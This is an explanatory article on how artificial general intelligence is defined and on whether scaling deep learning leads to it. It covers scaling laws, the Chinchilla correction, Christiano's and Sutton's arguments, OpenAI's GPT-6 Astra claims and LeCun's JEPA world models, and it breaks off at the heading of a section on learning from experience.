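# AGI research and incremental deep-learning progress in industry

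## What artificial general intelligence means and how its pursuit split from the rest of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in its broadest use, means an AI system that can match people across most cognitive tasks, from reading and reasoning to planning and learning a new job. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of them, such as playing chess or catching spam. For decades most AI researchers built narrow systems, and the few who still pursued AGI worked at the edge of the field. Several of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their aim. But much of the industry's daily work goes into incremental improvements to large neural networks, and researchers disagree about whether that work leads to AGI, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they define AGI differently.

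### How a current AI system comes about

GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is a neural network. It consists of a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text as numbers, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the result is a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Deep learning is the method for setting the weights of a network with many layers. A training program compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Programmers don't write in the rules of grammar or chemistry. A network's architecture is the plan for how its layers connect. The "T"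 in GPT stands for transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network predicts what comes next in a passage, and training adjusts its weights to make the real continuation more likely. The text supplies the right answers, so no one has to label anything, and developers can use as much text as they can collect. This one task teaches many skills, because predicting the next line of a proof, a contract or a Python program well takes some grasp of mathematics, law or programming.

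Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic test, a human rater or another model scores the attempt. The training program then changes the weights to make the steps that led to a good score more likely. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the product of years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend). The weights normally stay fixed after training. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, described current models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, 2026).

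All of this uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Astra was OpenAI's largest training run up to its release, with pretraining on more than 100,000 graphics processors, chips that do many multiplications at once, at a site in Texas, according to a company researcher quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Each year, compute per dollar rose about 1.5 times and spending about 2.5 times. At that pace, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. Incremental progress means gains from more compute, more data and refinements to an existing architecture and training method. Its defenders rely heavily on scaling laws, fitted formulas that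 predict how a model's error falls as compute and data grow.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition specifies what a system must achieve but not how it must do so. It also suggests a way to measure progress, by the price of the work a system can do.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see two faults in defining AGI by the economically valuable work a system does. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear economic value, and legal or social barriers might keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. They propose separating two things that the term "AGI" combines: performance, which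 is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. They sort generality into two classes, narrow and general, and give examples as of September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
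| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the Grammarly writing checker | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results do not raise its rating. The tasks need not be physical, but they must include metacognitive ones, which depend on how a system handles its own knowledge, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the division into "narrow" and "general" is too coarse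 and proposed five degrees of generality.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested on ten faculties that include perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. These standards can differ widely, since a system that outperforms half of all adults at tax law would still do worse than nearly everyone who practises it.

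Hassabis sets the bar much higher. In a January 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". It would have to match the best that any human mind has done, such as a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, or a new kind of art rather than a pastiche of old ones. He also included physical skill. When Kantrowitz suggested that this sounded more like superintelligence, Hassabis disagreed, because Einstein developed general relativity with an ordinary human brain. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity,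 which Einstein did in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives a version with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905 as the target.

These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a company trains a model on every kind of office job: accounting, contract law, programming, marketing. The model does nearly all of them without supervision, and better than 99% of the people who hold those jobs. It cannot learn kinds of work that were missing from its training, it has no body, and it has never come up with a new theory. Under OpenAI's charter this is AGI, unless "most economically valuable work" includes physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Under the Levels scheme the model is not general,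 because Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality.

If the same system could learn a new occupation from its manual and soon do the job as well as a seasoned professional, it would be an Exceptional AGI, the level at which Morris and colleagues also place OpenAI's threshold. Hassabis would still not call it AGI, because it has neither invented anything on Einstein's scale nor controlled a body. If the system could learn but was only a little better than the median professional, and needed a person to set and check each task, it would still be a Competent AGI, because Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. It would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "highly autonomous" systems.

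At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His case rests largely on computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person would (Fortune, 2026). That fits the emphasis on work in OpenAI's charter, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI published no score for Astra on one of its own benchmarks of economic work, which is the sort of evidence the charter's definition calls for. In the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler), which seems hard to test for.

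Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean the Competent level. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", though the same revised text lists candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science, among recent AI results. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January that AGI was five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported that by October he had cut that estimate to two or three years. Much of the disagreement among well-informed observers comes from differing definitions. Unless another definition is named, AGI below means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, which is close to the Competent level.

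### How the general aim got lost and came back

The founders of AI wanted to build general intelligence. The field took its name from a proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where John McCarthy and colleagues planned to study how to make a computer use human language and how to arrange "neuron nets", the ancestors of today's neural networks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who considers the proposal ambitious, quotes McCarthy's opinion that the major obstacle was an inability to write the right programs, more than a shortage of machine capacity. Deep learning has since reversed that emphasis, because developers supply vast capacity and find the program through training. Confidence remained high for years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*.

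No machine had general intelligence by 1985. Researchers had moved towards problems with a definite test, and industry had invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from a specialist's knowledge. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) recall in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that deep learning was meanwhile neglected for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson later defeated champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* cites both among its examples of superhuman performance in a single domain. The narrow approach was appealing because a chess program's makers could count its wins, publish them and use them to raise money, whereas partial progress towards general intelligence is hard to measure.

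The term "AGI" came from people outside this consensus. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, but it did not catch on. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted a better title than "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's article. Goertzel dates the suggestion to about 2002, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Goertzel had rejected "strong AI" partly because it implied that everyone else's work was weak, and partly because philosophers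 already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He also conceded that no real intelligence is totally general.

The name AGI grew out of a complaint that hardly anyone worked on the problem. Goertzel (2007) attributed the "distressingly little research" to AGI being harder in practice than narrow AI and harder mathematically than the abstract theory of an unlimited intelligence. Mainstream AI researchers did not share the outlook, so AGI researchers started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*. At that point the split was institutional, with separate meetings and publications and very different levels of funding.

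Legg carried the idea into industry. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to "solve intelligence"; Google later bought the company. OpenAI followed in 2015, though it described its goal more loosely at first than its reputation suggests. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) contrasts the original goal, working out how AI could best serve humanity, with the 2018 charter, which made AGI the mission. The programmer Simon Willison, who has traced the yearly wording of OpenAI's mission statement, reports that it referred to "digital intelligence" until 2021, when "general-purpose artificial intelligence" replaced the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that the company published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter does.

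DeepMind's best-known early systems were narrow. AlphaGo played Go, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes. Language models changed this. Before 2020, a company that wanted software to translate, summarise and answer questions would usually train a separate model for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, could attempt all three from a typed instruction or a few examples, with no further training. By 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig were arguing that such models were already AGI, because generality is the property that counts. Morris and colleagues answered that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is general but not good enough, and rated that year's models "Emerging". Three years later, Astra, a single system that OpenAI sells to businesses, fills in a draft tax return, lays out a circuit board and helps improve a result on prime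 numbers.

That makes the old boundary hard to draw, and three questions now divide people. The first is whether current work aims at AGI at all. An engineer who makes Astra cheaper to run may be bringing general intelligence nearer or just improving a product, and a company's mission statement is not enough to tell which. The second is whether anyone yet knows the techniques that AGI requires. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that large models will certainly be a key component of AGI, but that one or two more big breakthroughs are probably necessary in areas such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. By his account, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun considers large models a dead end. The third is what to do if the techniques are not yet known: keep enlarging what works, fund ideas that may never work, split the money between both, or give up AGI as a goal. Hassabis,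 whose lab has Google's money and a large research staff, chose to pursue scaling and new architectures at the same time.

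## The view that incremental deep learning leads to general intelligence

Some researchers think the field already has the techniques it needs for AGI, at least in outline. On this view, a lab would reach general intelligence by continuing its current work, with bigger training runs, better data and steady small improvements. OpenAI came to this belief through experiments. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Brockman agreed that the company's researchers had noticed that extra compute kept improving a program that played the video game Dota, and had then asked where else it would help. For language models, researchers found a formula for the effect of extra compute.

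### How error falls as compute grows

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from under a thousand to 1.5 billion weights and measured the loss of each. To get the loss, take each token (a word or word fragment) in a text the model has not seen, look up the probability the model gave to that token, and take the negative logarithm. The loss is the average over all tokens. Zero would mean perfect prediction. When the team divided the compute well between model size and amount of text, the loss L fell with compute C as a power law:

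$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

The fit held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. The exponent is only −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and a hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 percent. The table applies the constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for their own dataset. A petaflop-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, and training GPT-3 took about 3,600 of them.

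| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Cut from first row | Typical probability given to the right next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.24 | none | 11% |
| 300 | 2.00 | 11% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1.78 | 21% | 17% |

Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute, or ten years of growth at the past decade's rate of fourfold per year.

The regularity has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the later studies and finds that nearly all of them get an exponent near 0.05 when they fit a plain power law. It also reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A lab can usually afford only one training run at the largest size, so such a forecast is worth a lot of money.

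The loss curve can't reach zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next, so researchers usually add a constant to the power law for the lowest loss even an ideal model could reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this constant and treats the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one range of compute to another.

### Why a small drop in loss seemed worth the money

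An 11 percent improvement for ten times the compute may matter more than it seems, because small gains per token compound. In the table, going from 300 to 3,000 petaflop-days raises the probability of the correct next token from about 14 to 17 percent. Over a hundred-token passage, the larger model's probability for the actual text is nearly three billion times the smaller model's.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance between a model's loss and the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is a better measure than the loss itself, and that a small decrease in this distance might bring a large improvement in quality. Nobody knows the true floor, but if it were 1.5, a fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.78 would remove more than 40 percent of the avoidable error.

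The average loss also hides which predictions are improving. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase, but others depend on understanding, such as the final figure in a worked physics problem. Once a model predicts the easy tokens well, further reductions in loss have to come from the hard ones. Kaplan and colleagues used the phrase "more is different" and compared the loss curve to economic growth, which is smooth in total and doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. The range of skills GPT-3 had when it came out later that year looked like an example of this.

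Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then produce the same gain in intelligence. Altman considered this worthwhile because he believed the economic value of each further gain rises faster than exponentially.

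### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that if a lab had ten times as much compute, it should make its model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Labs followed the advice, and the largest models grew from 175 billion weights to 530 billion while the training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

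Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times bigger and train on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tasks, and it needs much less compute to run.

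The earlier advice was wrong because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights at each step, and a training program normally lowers it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and took the results for shorter runs from partway through longer ones. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the shorter runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of the models were also very small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later reproduced the old result by copying the original batch size (the amount of text per adjustment) and learning-rate schedule, so this explanation is fairly secure.

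Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a symptom of the problem. Under their recipe, the amount of training text grew so slowly with compute that two of their fitted curves contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. They guessed that the trend would break down there or earlier. Under the 2022 recipe, the amount of text grows as the square root of compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' own estimate of how loss depends on data, the limit that the amount of text sets on loss would then fall almost as fast as the predicted loss, with an exponent of about 0.048 instead of the earlier recipe's 0.03, which would remove most of the contradiction.

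The revised scaling rule gives mixed support to the view that incremental progress is enough. The trend in loss held, and labs got a better model for the same compute by changing the ratio of model size to training text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that gain as a multiplier on compute. But the earlier rule, which shaped the industry's largest training runs for two years, was wrong, and nobody could tell from how well the curve fitted. The new ratio also requires far more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that larger, high-quality datasets would be key to any further scaling, and the supply of good human writing is finite.

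### Christiano's prosaic AGI

The first careful argument for this view predates scaling laws. In November 2016, before the transformer existed, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10 percent.

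One of his reasons was that he knew of no convincing argument against the possibility. Another was that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with a lot of compute and data had done surprisingly well against methods that required someone to understand how thinking works. He also thought that a person in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that an AGI might work, could easily have given a 10 to 20 percent probability to the same cluster of methods, so its appeal was not just a fashion of 2016. Finally, researchers could already write code that might work as an AGI, given enough compute and tuning.

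Christiano wanted to set priorities for safety research. If such a system might arrive, and nobody knew how to make it act on human wishes, then researchers had reason to start on the problem with existing methods instead of waiting for an insight that might never be necessary. He added that much of this work would carry over even if AGI needed something new, because it would probably still use many of the same techniques. A 10 percent probability is enough to justify this work, but far too low to support a company's claim to know the way to AGI. Christiano also thought that, if prosaic AGI was possible at all, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years, between 2026 and 2036.

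Christiano's term "prosaic" also covers more than incremental progress. The transformer was a new architecture, not a refinement of existing networks, but a system built on it could still be prosaic in his sense because the transformer is a way of arranging layers and not a theory of intelligence. Some disputes about whether AGI needs "new ideas" depend on whether a new architecture counts as one. Someone who thinks it does can agree with Christiano about the facts and still say they refute the incremental view.

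### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument that supporters of scaling quote most. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over seven decades of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation have won out because computation keeps getting cheaper. Available compute hardly changes over the few years of a typical project, so researchers who want better results build in human knowledge of the problem. This works at first, but then progress stalls. Over a slightly longer period, much more compute becomes available, and a general method that can use it wins.

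In Sutton's examples, search and learning outperformed methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors with deep learning. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge, and says search and learning are the two that seem to scale without limit.

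Sutton's "bitter lesson" had an obvious appeal for people building large language models, since a transformer trained on most of the internet contains very little hand-written knowledge and improves when its makers add compute. Sutton himself doesn't think the lesson supports them, or at least not for long. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that language models are clearly a way to use massive computation and are "in some ways" a classic case of the lesson, but said they also take in an enormous amount of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because such systems can always get more data. Language models would then be another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge losing to one that scales better.

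Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that nothing in principle prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge and adding the scalable method afterwards, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He suggested that people get locked into the first approach, but said he was speculating.

The cases in Sutton's essay support a claim about which methods tend to win, but they don't show that any particular method is enough for general intelligence. They also depended on invention as well as scale. Researchers had to work out how a program could learn by playing against itself, and vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. A person can accept the whole essay and still expect AGI to need another general method that nobody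 has found yet.

### Why labs treat products and AGI as the same work

If existing methods lead to AGI, the split between a company's research and its products should mostly disappear. Greg Brockman says that it has at OpenAI. In Stratechery's September 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he described the company's strategy as "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for both personal life and work. He thought that model releases and product releases now blur together.

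The technical part of the argument is that one general model serves all the products. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text, speech and image generation at OpenAI all use the GPT architecture, with small adjustments. Improving the shared model therefore improves every product, and making it more general also makes it easier to sell.

At the pace of the past decade, spending on the largest training runs would grow nearly a hundredfold in five years. No lab can pay for that for long without large revenue or investors who expect it. Brockman said OpenAI deploys its models partly "to help sustain the business."

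The third part is feedback. In the longer Versolexis transcript of his conversation with Kantrowitz, Brockman said that OpenAI's models had excellent scores in programming competitions but had never seen a real company's messy code, and that competitors got ahead. From about the middle of 2025, a team collected the ways real work differs from a competition, including awkward interruptions, and built training environments that reproduced them. Brockman judged by April 2026 that OpenAI had caught up. The company learned what to train next by watching customers use a product, and the resulting skill went into the general model.

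This is a good argument for work on the shared model, but it covers less of the company than Brockman's slogan suggests. He told Stratechery that when ChatGPT took off in late 2022, the login system became a major bottleneck and took a great deal of work to fix. That work was not AGI research. Brockman also conceded that a more intelligent model does not necessarily improve ordinary chat if people use it in place of a search engine.

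Product demand can also narrow research. In 2026, OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, as a product because it belonged to a different branch of the technology and the company lacked the compute to pursue both, but it continued the research for robotics. Kantrowitz pointed out that Hassabis had said an image generator felt closest to AGI to him, since it must have some grasp of how objects interact. He asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. Brockman answered "Absolutely" and added that a company in this field has to make a bet.

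### What Brockman said in April and September 2026

The interview published on April 1 contains the plainest statement of the incremental view by any frontier lab leader. Brockman said there had been a debate about how far text models could go, and that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI". By "text models" he meant the whole GPT series, including its speech and image abilities. As evidence, he mentioned a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and got a solution from OpenAI's model in twelve hours.

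Kantrowitz mentioned that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought AGI had arrived, and Brockman put himself at "70, 80%". He called current systems "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find basic. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and described it as a system that could do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer. This is narrower than matching people across most cognitive tasks, since some of those don't involve a computer. He said that where to draw the line was more a feeling than a science.

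Five months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said of AGI to the Washington Post, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The change is consistent with his April description, because Astra's main new ability is computer use. Before computer use, he told Stratechery, an AI could use a program only if someone had written a special connector for it, which many programs don't support.

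When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, referring to the company's earlier agreement with Microsoft (Siegler). The claim therefore had no legal effect. Brockman also gave no date for AGI's arrival. He told reporters that it had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment, as he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). According to Gizmodo, he expects people to look back in a couple of years and place its creation at "about this time".

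If AGI did come in bits and pieces, it came as the incremental view predicts, but outsiders can't check how incremental the pieces were. Brockman declined to discuss Astra's size or architecture with Stratechery. Based on the public record, the model could be a bigger version of its predecessors or contain a substantial new method.

### From lower loss to particular abilities

The weakest step in the case is the inference from lower loss to the abilities people want. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss brings better performance on relevant language tasks. Chinchilla is evidence that it does, on average. Trained with the same compute as Gopher, it did better across many tasks, and its score on MMLU, a large exam in many subjects, was more than 7 percent higher.

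Researchers cannot predict from an average improvement in loss which abilities a model will gain next, or when. Nobody could have predicted from an exponent of 0.05 that a model would learn to translate at one level of loss and to fill in a tax return at another. The GPT-4 forecast has the same limit. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* calls it capability prediction, but OpenAI predicted how well the model would guess the next token of code, and a model can do this well and still write programs that fail.

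Some abilities may not show up in the loss. Researchers measure loss on a model whose weights no longer change, so the curve can't show whether a system would keep learning on the job. The curve also describes only pretraining, so it is less useful to a lab that gets more of its gains from reinforcement learning. These limits are easy to miss in Altman's logarithmic rule because it refers to "intelligence", although the measurements are of loss.

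Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, doubts that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed". He is quoted in *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026), a blog post that collects remarks by leading figures in AI. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a hundredfold increase in scale would cut loss by 21 percent, but the formula doesn't show whether that would be a transformation.

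One reply from people who hold the incremental view is to extrapolate abilities directly rather than the loss. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper who now runs Anthropic, is quoted in the same post as saying that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", it looks as if AGI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. This approach avoids having to infer abilities from the loss, and the rapid rise in benchmark scores since then fits Amodei's view better than the view of those who expected a stall. But the extrapolation still depends on which abilities people chose to measure.

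Brockman replies more practically that a lab doesn't need to know in advance which abilities will emerge from a bigger model, because it can train the model, find out what it can't do, and then work on that, as OpenAI did with real-world code. He also regards how a model stores new knowledge as a detail, though many people think that AGI must store it in its weights. He told Stratechery that letting a model write notes to itself in a scratchpad had gone much further than seemed reasonable, and that two years earlier people would have insisted on giving models much longer inputs instead. He expects automated researchers to speed up the whole process.

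This is a strong reply for any missing ability that a lab can identify and score. Programming suits it very well, since a test shows whether the code works. The reply is weaker for skills where nobody can quickly judge an attempt, such as choosing a research direction that succeeds in ten years. Brockman thinks that technology looks like one smooth exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts from close up. If so, a lab still needs new ideas, and the incremental view becomes a bet that companies like OpenAI will find them in the ordinary course of improving their models.

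## The view that general intelligence needs ideas the industry neglects

Several prominent researchers, including some who invented methods that the industry now scales, doubt that companies will find the missing ideas just by improving their models. They think the largest labs put most of their effort into one kind of system and too little into what should replace or complete it, but they disagree about what that is. Yann LeCun objects to the training objective, and David Silver and Richard Sutton to the source of the data. François Chollet thinks the field measures the wrong quantity, Gary Marcus wants networks to work with explicit symbols, and Ilya Sutskever thinks current models generalise badly for reasons that nobody has worked out.

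### Predicting the state of the world instead of the next word

In February 2025 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the news agency AFP that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025).

One of his arguments is that errors accumulate, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is about 37 percent for a hundred tokens and one in 23,000 for a thousand. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that a model can't recover now looks wrong. Current models write long chains of reasoning in which they go back and correct wrong steps, and Astra couldn't draft tax returns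 if every error were permanent.

LeCun's other argument, about what text leaves out, has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. People blind from birth become generally intelligent without this visual data, so the comparison can't show that sight is necessary. But they still act on the world and feel the results, unlike a model trained only on text.

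One remedy would be to train on video as on text, by predicting what comes next. This is harder with video because a model can't list every possible next frame, as a language model can list every token in its vocabulary and give each a probability. A model that has to predict the frame pixel by pixel uses much of its capacity on details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun asked how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as part of the answer.

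Suppose a robot arm has to stand a tipped cup upright. The context is the camera's current image, o_t, and the target is the next image, o_{t+1}, taken after the arm makes some movement a_t. A neural network called the encoder, E, turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. A second network, the predictor P, uses the context's embedding and the movement to predict the target's embedding. Neither network draws the next image. In lecture slides from September, LeCun (2025) describes the same operations for any observation and a transformed version of it.

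Training adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, which *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robotics paper, writes in essentially this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. Since the loss doesn't require reconstructing the image, the encoder can drop whatever doesn't help predict the next step. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) applies the method to forecasting how a whole distribution changes from one period to the next. It similarly argues that a forecaster that had to reproduce every cell would waste capacity on detail that no decision uses.

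The second term, R(E), is there to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding and the predictor reaches zero error just by repeating it. Some researchers prevent collapse by computing the target's embedding with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and others penalise embeddings that vary too little. In 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the embeddings onto randomly chosen directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. A collapsed encoder produces a single spike in every direction, so its penalty is large. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution's projections in all directions determine the whole distribution, so checking many directions approximates checking the whole.

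After training, the robot can plan. The encoder also embeds an image of the goal, in this case the upright cup. The planner proposes a sequence of movements, and the predictor runs forward from the present embedding one movement at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next. The planner tries many sequences and picks the one whose last predicted embedding is closest to the goal's embedding. Collapse makes this planning impossible because if all embeddings are equal, every sequence ends at a distance of zero from the goal and the planner has no basis for choosing one.

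In *LeWorldModel*, Maes and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA from raw pixels, without a pretrained encoder, and used SIGReg to prevent collapse. Their model has 15 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-3. It did about as well as world models built on large pretrained networks across a range of simple two- and three-dimensional control tasks, and it planned up to 48 times faster. This is a good result for a method that was known for being unstable. But the model is far from being able to do an office job, and nobody has yet shown that JEPA scales to general abilities as language models have.

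Even the planning step may be less reliable than it looks. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (November 2026) points out that preventing collapse doesn't make the distances between embeddings meaningful, yet planners use those distances to choose actions. On a task with cups, three standard remedies, including LeWorldModel's, prevented collapse but left the embeddings of tipped and upright cups mixed together. A robot arm could therefore get close to its goal by the planner's measure while the cup was still on its side. The paper proposes training the encoder to tell the real future state from other candidates. A collapsed encoder would give every candidate the same probability, which raises the loss, so training discourages collapse.

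The disagreement between LeCun and the language-model companies is narrower than it sounds. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reads LeCun's position as a claim about learnability. A large enough network could represent a world model, so the open question is whether it can learn one from text alone. Experiments could settle that, but the question no longer fits the companies' main models as well, since they now take in images and sound too.

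### Learning from experience

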